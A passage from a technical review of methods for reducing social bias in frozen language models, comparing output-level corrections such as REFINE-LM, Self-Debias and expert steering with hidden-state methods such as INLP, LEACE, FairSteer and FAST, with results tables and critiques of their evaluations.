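| DistilBERT | 0.1487 | 0.0189 | 87% |
| BERT | 0.2335 | 0.0242 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 0.1303 | 0.0283 | 78% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 80% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3535 | 0.0531 | 85% |
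| "Llama 2 7B Instruct" | 0.0814 | 0.0622 | 24% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.2865 | 0.0323 | 89% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.4228 | 0.0893 | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.1185 | 0.0372 | 69% |

The reductions for ethnicity, religion and nationality are mostly similar in size. For example, RoBERTa's intensity for ethnicity fell from 0.0882 to 0.0082. Bias also improved for most individual groups, but got slightly worse for a few where it was already near zero, such as the Orthodox and African groups.

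The exception is the "Instruct" model, which according to the supplement is CodeLlama 7B Instruct, a programming model related to Llama 2. It started with the least gender bias, but that can't fully explain the result, since Llama 2 7B started with only a little more and improved by 80%. On the other three kinds of bias, CodeLlama's scores fell by 63% to 69%. Qureshi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

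Both Llama 2 chat models started with more gender bias than the base versions, perhaps partly because they concentrate more probability on one answer. Bias intensity is calculated from differences between probabilities, so a model that does this scores higher than one that has the same preference but spreads its probability more widely. For the same reason, a debiasing layer that flattens the probabilities can lower the score, because reducing them all shrinks the differences between them, even if their ratios stay the same.

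UnQover's two error measures fell as well. RoBERTa's positional error on religion, which measures how much the order of the names matters, dropped from 0.7047 to 0.0481. Qureshi and colleagues count this as a further benefit, but flattening would also produce it, since swapping the names hardly changes a list in which every candidate has about the same probability.

### What the test set held out

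The test questions differed from the training questions but overlapped with them. For gender, Qureshi and colleagues trained the layer on 60 first names and tested it on 40 others (48 and 16 for RoBERTa). They also list four contexts, such as sitting in a park, two for training and the other two for testing. The other kinds of bias have only one name per group, such as "American", so the same groups appear in both sets and the split is between contexts, with eight for training and six for testing. For nationality, however, the paper gives a total of only twelve contexts, so either one of the numbers is wrong or at least two contexts appear in both sets.

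All 70 occupations in the gender questions appear in both training and testing, as do all 64 attributes for nationality and all 50 for ethnicity and for religion. A low score on the test set is therefore evidence that the correction works for new names in familiar kinds of sentences, but the test doesn't measure whether it works for occupations that were absent from training.

This overlap would be a serious problem for a fine-tuned model, which could learn to treat "senator" as a special case. A layer that receives only eight or ten probabilities has much less opportunity to memorise an occupation, so the overlap probably inflates its results less. If the layer has learned to make those probabilities more even, it should easily do the same for new attributes and for questions unrelated to stereotypes.

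Training was quick on the small models. With RoBERTa, it took 718 seconds on the gender questions and 4,023 seconds on the largest set, which has about a million questions on nationality. Training on the gender questions took 17.4 hours with Llama 2 13B, because the larger model has to process every question even though its weights never change.

Qureshi and colleagues compare each model only with itself before and after debiasing. They don't test a fine-tuned model, a model trained on rebalanced text or another post-hoc correction. The 90% reduction for BERT is in the same quantity that the training minimised. A model fine-tuned with the same reward might have done as well or better.

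### Does the layer leave other abilities intact?

To test usefulness, Qureshi and colleagues used 600 questions from MCTest, a set of short reading passages with four possible answers per question. They counted how often the correct answer was the model's most probable token, and how often it was among the top three or the top five. They conclude that accuracy is equal with and without the layer. Their figures support this for the top answer but not for the others:

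| Model | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.94 → 0.76 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.83 → 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.80 |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.96 → 0.91 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.99 → 0.97 | 1.00 → 0.98 |

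For Llama 2 7B, the drop from 0.94 to 0.76 means the correct answer disappeared from the top five on about 108 of the 600 questions. Sampling error could account for only about 4 points of this 18-point drop. The drops for the other models are smaller, and the 13B chat model had none.

Each model had four layers, one for each kind of bias, and all four gave the same accuracies to two decimal places. Layers that had learned something specific about religion or gender would probably have differed a little on 600 questions. Identical results would be expected if all four had learned roughly the same flattening, though the paper does not consider this.

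Even the unchanged top-1 accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends only on which token is most probable. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the layer reduces this to 0.3, which is still the highest. Accuracy stays the same if the program always picks the most probable token. But if it samples tokens according to their probabilities, as chat systems often do, the layer reduces how often the model is right from nine times in ten to three.

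After the correction, "He" is still the most probable answer in the accountant example, as is "Afghan" in the aeroplane example, so a program that always takes the top token would give the same stereotyped answers as before. Qureshi and colleagues therefore advise users to draw on the top $k$ tokens, so that the answers are unbiased on average, but the losses on MCTest appear when those tokens are used. On this evidence, using the whole list removes more of the bias but loses accuracy that taking only the top answer would keep.

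### Questions with a right answer

A good correction would even out the probabilities of the two names when the text gives no reason to choose between them, and leave the model's output unchanged when it does. Whether REFINE-LM can do this depends on the layer's input, which Qureshi and colleagues describe as the top $k$ elements of the output distribution, without the question or any hidden state. If that description is complete, the layer must apply the same correction to any two questions that produce the same $k$ probabilities, even if only one of them has a right answer.

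The layer might still tell them apart indirectly, since a model is often more confident when the text contains the answer. But confidence is an unreliable clue because strong stereotypes also raise it, as when the model gave "Afghan" 0.79 with no support in the text.

The only direct evidence comes from an earlier version of the method. In a workshop talk, Couceiro (2023), in *Mitigating inherent biases in language models by reinforcement learning*, showed four answerable questions about Gerald and Jennifer. The model was DistilBERT and the layer covered five tokens. In each question the text makes clear which of the two is the hunter:

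| The hunter | Question | Right answer | DistilBERT: Gerald / Jennifer | With the layer: Gerald / Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer | Who was a hunter? | Jennifer | 0.502 / 0.214 | 0.065 / 0.275 |
| Gerald | Who was a hunter? | Gerald | 0.769 / 0.049 | 0.283 / 0.101 |
| Jennifer | Who can never be a hunter? | Gerald | 0.687 / 0.131 | 0.234 / 0.105 |
| Gerald | Who can never be a hunter? | Jennifer | 0.883 / 0.017 | 0.496 / 0.021 |

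DistilBERT ranked Gerald first every time, which was correct on two questions. Adding the layer reversed the first answer and raised the number correct to three. This suggests that the layer does more than flatten the probabilities. The reversal is also hard to explain if the layer receives only a ranked list of numbers, since it would have to move the second-ranked candidate above the top-ranked one based only on the pattern of those numbers.

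In the two cases where DistilBERT was already right, the correct answer remained more probable, but by a much smaller margin. In the second question, Gerald was nearly 16 times as probable as Jennifer before the correction and less than 3 times as probable after it. In the third, the ratio fell from about 5 to about 2. So this version of the layer weakened justified preferences along with unjustified ones. Couceiro lists better performance on answerable questions among the talk's conclusions, but four examples are too few to establish it.

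In the 2024 paper, Qureshi and colleagues describe a proper test, which they made by turning their test set into answerable questions. One question introduces Pamela as a babysitter and then asks who was a babysitter, and both "Pamela" and "she" count as correct. They report MCTest results but no scores for this test. Since the questions already exist, running them with and without the layer would be the most useful next experiment.

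In practice, REFINE-LM's layer handles only one kind of bias at a time, and Qureshi and colleagues consider stacking several layers inefficient. The layer also works only on one-word answers. In a longer text, the model predicts each token in turn, and most of those predictions, such as whether a comma or "the" comes next, have nothing to do with social groups. A layer that evened out the candidates' probabilities at every step would soon produce nonsense, so extending REFINE-LM to free text would require a way to decide when to apply the layer.

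### Self-Debias: a second reading of the same text

Self-Debias, the method that Schick and colleagues introduced in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021), avoids that problem by using the model itself to decide which words need correcting. It trains nothing. At each step the frozen model predicts the next word twice, once from the ordinary text $x$ and once from the same text after a sentence announcing that what follows discriminates against people, for instance because of their gender. The method then compares the two probabilities of each word $w$:

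$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{bias description}, x)$$

A negative difference means that the description made the word more likely, which the method takes as a sign of bias. It scales such words down and leaves the others alone:

$$\tilde p(w) \propto \begin{cases} p(w \mid x) & \text{if } \Delta(w) \ge 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta(w)}\, p(w \mid x) & \text{if } \Delta(w) < 0 \end{cases}$$

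The decay constant $\lambda$ controls how strong the correction is. As an invented example, suppose a model continues "The woman worked as a" with "nurse" at a probability of 0.30, and the bias description raises this to 0.50. The difference is −0.20, so with $\lambda = 10$ the method multiplies 0.30 by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. If the description made no other word more likely, the probability of "nurse" is about 0.055 after renormalization. With $\lambda = 50$ it would be close to zero.

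Because the second prediction is based on the whole text, the correction can vary with the question. At a comma, for example, the bias description should have little effect on the prediction, so the method should leave the probabilities nearly unchanged. The method also works on free text, and it can handle several kinds of bias at once by using one description for each and taking the most negative difference.

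However, Self-Debias's formula does not compare one group with another. REFINE-LM's reward measures whether the model treats John and Mary equally, while Self-Debias lowers the probability of "nurse" after "the woman" without checking how probable the word is after "the man". Self-Debias also depends on the model having learned what discriminatory text looks like. It misses a stereotyped word if the description doesn't make that word more probable, and it suppresses a harmless word if the description does make that word more probable. A larger $\lambda$ suppresses these harmless words more strongly and raises perplexity. Every token also requires at least two runs of the model.

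### Small models that steer a large one

Another way to get a context-dependent correction is to train separate small models and use the difference between them. Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, adapted a method that others had developed to reduce toxic language. They fine-tuned one small model, the expert, on anti-stereotypical sentences and another, the anti-expert, on stereotypical ones. The sentences came from RedditBias, a collection of biased Reddit comments, and for gender there were only 505 of each kind. If $z$ stands for the frozen model's logits, and $z^+$ and $z^-$ for those of the expert and the anti-expert, the corrected probabilities are

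$$\tilde p = \text{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\right)$$

Softmax converts logits into probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. A word's score rises if the expert assigns it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and falls in the opposite case. The target model, expert and anti-expert must share a vocabulary, so a GPT-2 expert can't correct Llama. Training the experts took about 5 minutes, compared with about 20 minutes for fine-tuning the target model.

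Unlike the REFINE-LM experiments, this study includes a fine-tuned version of the same target model. Tong and colleagues report these scores, with 50 as the ideal stereotype score:

| Model and method | Stereotype score: gender / race / religion | Language modelling score: gender / race / religion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unmodified | 65.6 / 61.4 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.4 / 90.5 | 19.10 |
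| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | 62.5 / 58.2 / 57.4 | 93.1 / 92.9 / 89.8 | 27.12 |
| GPT-2 Medium, with experts | 63.1 / 50.1 / 46.9 | 92.4 / 90.8 / 87.5 | 20.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, unmodified | 67.3 / 63.9 / 62.8 | 94.9 / 92.2 / 92.2 | 10.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 62.9 / 61.4 / 52.3 | 94.6 / 94.9 / 94.1 | 11.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with experts | 62.4 / 51.4 / 56.1 | 92.8 / 88.3 / 84.9 | 11.03 |

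The experts brought the stereotype score closer to 50 than fine-tuning did in four of the six comparisons, though the two methods differ by less than a point on gender. Fine-tuning kept a higher language modelling score in all six, by as much as 9 points for religion on Llama. The experts had better perplexity on GPT-2 and tied with fine-tuning on Llama. The researchers fine-tuned Llama with LoRA, a parameter-efficient method, because they ran out of memory for full fine-tuning.

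The comparison somewhat favors the experts. Tong and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 5 and chose $\alpha = 1$ because it brought the stereotype score closest to 50, and they use the same score to report their results. They had no equivalent setting to tune for the fine-tuned model. Each result comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The training text may have mattered even more. On GPT-2, fine-tuning against gender bias increased the difference in toxicity between texts about men and women from 0.23 to 2.66, while the experts reduced it to 0.18. Tong and colleagues suspect that the toxic language in RedditBias caused the increase. That would also explain why the experts did better, since both were trained on Reddit text and subtracting one from the other should largely cancel what they have in common. A variant that replaced the fine-tuned expert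 with the same small pretrained model without fine-tuning raised GPT-2's perplexity to 27.06, almost the same as after fine-tuning GPT-2 itself. This fits the explanation, since the Reddit style no longer cancelled. Cleaner training text might therefore give different results.

The experts do worse on another measure of bias, the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart a model's next-word probabilities are for different groups, so lower is better. On race, the experts brought Llama's stereotype score from 63.9 to 51.4 but nearly tripled this distance, from 9.96 to 28.31, whereas fine-tuning reduced it to 8.05. With the experts, the model chose about evenly between StereoSet's two options, but its other predictions differed more between groups. Tong and colleagues consider the stereotype score the more suitable measure, but it is hard to call the experts a success when the result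 depends so much on the measure.

One advantage of working on the output is that the correction is visible. In sentences about hospital staff that Tong and colleagues examined, the smaller GPT-2 was about ten times as likely to predict "nurse" for a woman as for a man. The correction lowered "nurse" for women, as intended. But the expert had learned from sentences such as "The woman works as a doctor" and the anti-expert from the same sentence with "nurse", so the correction tended to penalise the word itself, not only its link with women. On StereoSet's gender items, the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words both lost probability, and their total loss was about eleven times as large as the shift between them. The researchers suggest adding sentences like "The man works as a nurse" to the expert's training data.

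The correction also requires extra computation for every token, which the short training time does not reflect. Two copies of GPT-2 Small have 248 million parameters in total and the target has 345 million, so the correction adds roughly 70% to the computation. With the Llama models it adds about 77%. The proportion shrinks as the target grows, and two experts of this size would add very little to the computation of a model with 90 billion parameters. REFINE-LM's layer adds almost nothing, whatever the size of the target.

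### Newer corrections and closed models

Recent methods try to make the correction more selective. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* proposes two training-free corrections to the logits. The dynamic one finds the layer at which the biasing context takes effect, extracts a vector representing the meaning of that context, and penalises only the tokens related to the stereotype. It reduced bias on StereoSet by 70% for Qwen2.5-7B and 62% for Llama, with fewer than 0.7% invalid answers. It handles the problem of justified preferences better than a layer that uses only probabilities. However, it has to read the hidden states to decide what to penalise, so it loses the advantage of working without access to the rest of the model.

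*COFT* (2026) corrects a model's output as it writes out its reasoning step by step, favouring continuations that stay stable when the words for a social group change. On Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B Instruct, it reports roughly 20–40% less bias than the strongest of four baselines, one of which was the expert method that Tong and colleagues adapted. All four baselines leave the weights unchanged, so the result provides little evidence about how such a correction compares with retraining.

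Methods that need logits don't work on a closed model that returns only text. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a method that doesn't need them. The model proposes a token, and a separate judge model scores it for bias and fluency. The tests use 200 fill-in prompts, half in English and half in Urdu, on GPT-4o mini and three small open models. *BiasFilter* (2025) also runs on closed models but works on longer pieces of text. It has the model write several possible continuations of a segment, scores them and keeps the less biased ones. Changing the number of continuations from three to seven made little difference to the bias score, which suggests that a few are enough.

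This kind of filtering never changes a probability directly, so it avoids the flattening seen in REFINE-LM, but it can only choose among the continuations the model generates. If all of them make the woman a nurse, the filter can't avoid the stereotype. And if the judge has learned the same stereotype, it may give "nurse" a good fairness score.

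## Correcting the hidden states of a frozen model

A correction to the hidden states can draw on much more information about the text than REFINE-LM's layer, which receives only eight or ten probabilities. It can also help in tasks that don't use the model's word probabilities, such as when a separate classifier sorts biographies by profession from BERT's hidden states. However, it requires access to the hidden states, so it can't be used with closed models.

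### Projection in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 768, and sentences about men had an average state of (4, 5) while the same sentences about women had an average of (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector that separates the groups is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Projection subtracts $(h \cdot v)\,v$ from each state $h$, where $h \cdot v$ is the state's component along $v$.

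For the men's average, the component along $v$ is 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4. Subtracting 6.4 times $v$, or (3.84, 5.12), leaves (0.16, −0.12). For the women's average, the component is 1.4, and subtracting (0.84, 1.12) also leaves (0.16, −0.12). The two averages are now equal, so any score that is a linear function of the corrected states has the same average for both groups.

### Finding the direction

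In a real model, the difference between "he" and "she" varies from sentence to sentence. SentenceDebias, which Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, introduced, looks for what these differences have in common. It starts from word pairs such as "he" and "she", collects natural sentences that contain one of the words, and makes a copy of each with the other word. The sentences come from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, television dialogue and spoken video reviews. BERT computes a state for both versions of sentence $i$, and $d_i$ is the difference between them. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences are largest overall:

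$$v_1 = \underset{\|v\|=1}{\arg\max}\ \sum_i (d_i \cdot v)^2$$

The next component is the direction at right angles to $v_1$ that captures most of what remains, and so on. SentenceDebias subtracts each state's projection onto the first $k$ components. (This description centres each pair of sentences on its midpoint. One equation in the paper subtracts each gender's overall average instead, which would cancel the average gender difference, so it is probably a slip.)

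The variety of sentences made some difference. Liang and colleagues used six tests of how closely BERT associates gender with careers, maths and science, where zero means no association. Varied sentences reduced the average size of the association from 0.354 to 0.256, while simple templates like "This is a ___" reduced it to 0.298. With varied sentences, five of the six tests improved, but the sixth went from 0.108 to −0.437, further from zero in the opposite direction.

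Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learns its directions from labelled examples. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the states, then removes the direction that the classifier relies on, which makes that classifier useless. A new classifier may still find gender in what is left, so the method trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats. With unit vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$ from $n$ rounds, which are all at right angles to one another, the correction is

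$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (h \cdot w_i)\,w_i$$

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the embeddings of words that leaned strongly male or female. A linear classifier initially separated the two groups perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, but only to 80.7% when they instead removed ten directions defined by hand-picked pairs such as "woman" and "man". Word pairs evidently don't capture all the ways these embeddings encode gender.

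Each round also removes a dimension that may carry other information, and for the biographies the researchers used 300 classifiers on BERT's 768-dimensional states. That many rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings with a single projection along the difference between the group averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the other relations between words less. One projection can be enough because, by a theorem in *LEACE* (2023), a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the groups have equal averages. The subtraction in the two-dimensional example made the averages equal in one step.

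### What else projection removes

Suppose the state (1, 1) came from a sentence about a grandmother and (4, 5) from the same sentence about a grandfather. After projection the two states are identical, so the model can't use them to choose between "she" and "he". Liang and colleagues acknowledge that "grandmother" and "she gave birth to me" should keep their gender, but they correct every sentence because they see no practical way to list the gender-neutral ones. When they corrected BERT's states, accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 92.7% to 89.1%, and the score for recognising grammatical sentences fell from 57.6 to 55.4. They suggest that pronouns no longer matched their context.

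The correction lowers accuracy more when the group and the task are correlated. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish happy tweets from sad ones, using tweets in African American English and Standard American English. When each dialect made up half of both classes, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When African American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, INLP lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. It also reduced the gap between the dialects in how often the classifier identified a class correctly most in this case, from 0.45 to 0.15.

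He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that some such conflict is unavoidable. Take a classifier that has to recognise nurses from their biographies. Let $m_1$ be the average state for nurses and $m_0$ the average for everyone else, and let $q_f$ and $q_m$ be the shares of women and men who are nurses. If men and women within each profession have the same average state, the overall averages for women and men differ by

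$$(q_f - q_m)(m_1 - m_0)$$

Erasing gender from the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero. If nursing is more common among women, it is zero only if $m_1 = m_0$, and then no linear classifier can recognise nurses. Letting the states of male and female nurses differ avoids this but leaves gender detectable within the profession.

He and colleagues therefore erase the attribute only within each task class. On chest X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy lost to ordinary erasure, but they did not test it on text. The method also leaves in place any information about the group that can be inferred from the task class. That is acceptable for their purpose, privacy, but a link between nursing and women may be the stereotype that a debiasing method should remove.

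### Making the smallest change

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the group averages equal while changing the states as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. Let $\delta$ be the difference between two groups' averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in a state vary together. With two groups, the LEACE formula reduces to

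$$h' = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Like the single projection, this method moves each state along the difference between the groups. But it measures the state's distance from the overall average instead of from zero, so a typical state hardly moves. In the example, with equal numbers of men and women, both averages end up at (2.5, 3), halfway between their old positions. The covariance matrix also adjusts for directions in which states vary for unrelated reasons. If the overall average is zero and the numbers in each state are uncorrelated with equal variance, the formula becomes ordinary projection. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to erase a concept is the same special case.

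*LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from BERT's hidden states by removing 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of it. When predicting professions from biographies, erasing gender with LEACE lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gender gap in correct predictions from 0.198 to 0.084. Ravfogel and colleagues had reported that with INLP, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2% and the gap from 0.184 to 0.095, though the two set-ups differ somewhat.

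However, much of LEACE's benefit disappeared when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the corrected states. Accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. This fits He and colleagues' result, since gender could still be detectable among people with the same profession, and a newly trained classifier could use it.

Linear methods can also miss information that is encoded non-linearly. Suppose that along some coordinate men's states cluster at −1 and +1 and women's at 0. The averages are equal, so a linear classifier learns nothing, but a small neural network can separate the groups by their distance from zero. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment with word embeddings, 35 rounds of INLP reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A language model's later layers are also non-linear,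 so they may be able to use the information that a linear correction leaves behind. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this by using a neural network's gradients to decide what to remove. LEACE's developers doubt that any general method could block every non-linear classifier without destroying useful information.

### Steering

Activation steering adds something to the hidden state instead of removing it. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest, for example one that ends with an unbiased answer and one that ends with a stereotyped answer. For $N$ pairs, the steering vector at layer $l$ is the average difference between their hidden states, and during use the correction adds a multiple of it:

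$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_l(\text{unbiased}_i) - h_l(\text{biased}_i)\right], \qquad h_l' = h_l + \alpha v_l$$

Adding the same vector to every state leaves the difference between two groups unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, (4, 5) and (1, 1) would still differ by (3, 4) whatever vector was added. Steering instead depends on the later layers turning the shifted state into a different answer.

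The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If it is too small, the answer stays the same, and if it is too large, the later layers receive states unlike any from training and the text deteriorates. Researchers usually address this by trying several values on held-out data. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) did so for each of six models, weighing bias against fluency.

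### FairSteer

A fixed vector has the same weakness as an indiscriminate projection, because it also changes states that need no correction. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, add a detector that decides when to steer. It is a linear classifier that reads the hidden state $h$ of the last token in the question and estimates the probability that the model's answer will be unbiased:

$$\hat y = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

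Here $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. If $\hat y$ is below 0.5, FairSteer adds its vector once, at full length, so there is no $\alpha$ to tune. Otherwise it leaves the state unchanged. Both parts work at a single layer, which the researchers chose by accuracy on 2,200 BBQ questions. For all six models the best layer was between 13 and 15.

The vector comes from 110 pairs of prompts, ten for each of BBQ's eleven categories. In one pair, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old have a meeting, and the question is who forgot about it. One prompt ends with the answer letter for the 58-year-old and the other with the letter for "Not enough information". Using 100 pairs per category instead of ten barely changed accuracy.

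The detector requires far more data. The researchers trained it on the models' answers to 58,492 BBQ questions and 10,266 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after setting aside a fifth for validation. They labelled stereotyped BBQ answers as biased, and correct BBQ answers and all MMLU answers as unbiased.

These are the results without worked examples in the prompt:

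| Model | BBQ accuracy: unmodified / vector always on / FairSteer | Ambiguous bias score: unmodified / vector always on / FairSteer | MMLU: unmodified / FairSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.21 / 39.30 / 46.28 | 2.44 / 0.93 / 1.04 | 47.13 / 46.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.60 / 52.84 / 74.02 | 5.86 / 0.05 / −0.82 | 53.53 / 53.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.00 / 62.21 / 90.22 | 13.62 / 0.71 / 1.46 | 68.37 / 68.34 |
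| Vicuna 7B | 41.33 / 55.48 / 65.38 | 6.78 / 0.29 / 1.47 | 49.90 / 49.59 |
| Vicuna 13B | 63.71 / 55.48 / 77.74 | 4.97 / 0.29 / 0.10 | 55.88 / 55.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.22 / 59.76 / 73.43 | 10.30 / 2.29 / 3.75 | 61.94 / 61.95 |

(The figures for the constant vector are identical for the two Vicuna models, so one set is probably a copying error.)

The vector alone brings the bias score close to zero, but with Llama 3 it lowers accuracy by nearly 9 points. Adding the detector produces a gain of 19 points instead. All the pairs contrast naming a person with declining to choose, so the vector may mainly encode "answer unknown". That would help on BBQ's ambiguous questions and hurt on the other half, where the text gives the answer. FairSteer as a whole must do more than make models decline, at least with Llama 3, because a model that always answered "unknown" would score 50%, and FairSteer's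 90.22% requires at least 80% accuracy on the questions with a definite answer.

FairSteer's detector was trained on data drawn from the same BBQ questions used to test it. Detectors trained on a single category of bias were mostly less than 80% accurate on other categories, so the BBQ results probably overstate how well FairSteer would recognise an unfamiliar bias.

The gains were much smaller on CrowS-Pairs, which has no "unknown" option. The stereotype scores fell by 0.4 to 1.5 points, and all six models still preferred the stereotype in 66% to 72% of pairs. When the models continued prompts about social groups, GPT-4 rated the bias lower for all six, by 0.2 to 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. An automatic measure of toxicity rose for two of the six.

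FairSteer largely preserved the models' general ability. The MMLU scores are weak evidence of this, because the detector was trained to leave such questions alone. But accuracy on ARC and OpenBookQA, two sets of science questions outside its training data, also changed by no more than 0.2 points. Perplexity rose noticeably only for Vicuna 7B, from 34.73 to 36.63. Li and colleagues compare FairSteer with a prompting method but not with any fine-tuned model.

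### Less bias or fewer answers?

*Beyond Bias Scores*, an October 2026 paper that shares its main title with the 2025 work on vacuous neutrality, examines whether steering only makes models decline. Its direction $v$ comes from the average difference between stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, and the correction is a scaled projection:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary projection. The main experiments use $\alpha = 8$, which reverses the component and makes it seven times as large.

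On Qwen2.5-7B, BBQ's ambiguous bias score fell in all eleven categories. But a closer check of six categories found that the correction switched the answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of ambiguous questions and on 20.8% of questions with a definite answer, where "unknown" is wrong. For religion, accuracy on questions with a definite answer fell from 48.4% to 8.4%. On Llama 3.2 3B, the rate of "unknown" answers hardly changed, and the bias score for questions with a definite answer fell in all six categories tested. The change in how often the model answered accounted for more than half of the improvement in only 17% of 99 combinations of settings. The problem is therefore far from universal, and readers can't tell from a method's description which models it will affect.

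The increase in perplexity varied as much between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, a correction strength of 2 raised perplexity by 30%, and a strength of 8 raised it nearly fivefold. On Mistral 7B, the same strength raised it by 1%.

The paper also proposes a different way to choose the direction. The method calculates how a small change in the hidden state would affect the logits of the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown" answers. It then picks the direction that most affects the difference between the first two and has no immediate effect on "unknown". On Qwen2.5-7B at strength 8, the new direction raised perplexity from 11.6 to 12.8, while the averaged direction raised it to 101.3. The new direction also slightly improved accuracy on questions with a definite answer. But it shifted preference by only 1.6 percentage points, against 0.4 for the averaged direction, and on Llama 3.2 3B it did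 worse than the averaged direction. The improvement apparently did not come from protecting the "unknown" answer, since similar directions without that constraint performed about as well.

### FAST: a trained module in one layer

Projection and steering apply a direction estimated in advance. *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents FAST, which instead trains a small debiasing layer inside the model. This layer can learn to treat the stereotype "women are nurses" differently from the fact "mothers give birth".

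To decide where to put the debiasing layer, the researchers run the model three times. Suppose that "nurse" has a probability of 0.30 after a prompt about a woman and 0.10 after the same prompt about a man (invented numbers). They then run the prompt about the man again, but replace the hidden state at one layer with the hidden state from the prompt about the woman. If the probability of "nurse" rises to 0.25, the replacement has restored 0.15 of the 0.20 difference. The layer with the largest average effect is the decisive one. In BERT, this was the last layer.

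FAST adds a two-layer network beside the feed-forward part of that layer, the part that transforms each token's state separately:

$$\text{FFN}'(h) = \text{FFN}(h) + f(hK'^\top)V'$$

Only $K'$ and $V'$ learn, and $f$ is a non-linear function. The training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{bias}} + a\,L_{\text{prompt}} + b\,L_{\text{group}}$$

The first term is the average gap in probability between a stereotype and its counterfactual. The others penalise changes to the model's predictions on the prompts and on neutral openings such as "Mom is ___". The researchers set the weights $a$ and $b$, which control the strength of the correction, to 40 and 0.1.

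To check what else the module changes, they built a set of facts about social groups that should survive debiasing. The retention score is the percentage of these on which the corrected model gives the same answer as the original. They also reworded known stereotypes to test whether the correction depends on exact phrasing. The BERT and GPT-2 results below are for gender:

| Model | StereoSet stereotype score | CrowS-Pairs stereotype score | Reworded stereotypes | Language modelling score | Retention |
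|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.28 → 51.16 | 57.25 → 49.69 | 59.17 → 50.80 | 84.17 → 86.30 | 95.83 |
| GPT-2 | 62.65 → 54.91 | 56.87 → 51.62 | 60.26 → 53.83 | 91.01 → 89.42 | 82.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.28 → 55.70 | 65.41 → 51.57 | 66.16 → 54.79 | 88.83 → 86.89 | 78.57 |

The BERT results are very good, but the method is less precise on the text-generating models, where roughly one fact in five changed. The retention test also seems small. Most of the BERT scores for gender are exact multiples of 1/48, which suggests the test has about 48 facts, so a score of 95.83% would mean that two answers changed.

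The penalties are essential for preserving facts and language modelling ability. Without them ($a = 0$), BERT's stereotype score was an almost perfect 50.03, but retention fell to 43.75% and the language modelling score to 58.53, not far above the 50 expected from random choices. The module's location also matters, since a module in layers 1 to 5 hardly reduced the bias, and one in layers 6 to 10 reduced it but lost more of the facts.

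### Access, cost and strength

All of these methods need access to the hidden states, but they differ in what else they require:

| Method | Needed to build it | Extra work for each corrected state | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentenceDebias | Word pairs and natural sentences | $k$ projections | Number of components, $k$ |
| INLP | States labelled by group | One fixed matrix multiplication | Number of rounds |
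| LEACE | States labelled by group | One projection, for two groups | Nothing; it always equalises the averages |
| Steering | Paired prompts | One vector addition | $\alpha$ and the choice of layers |
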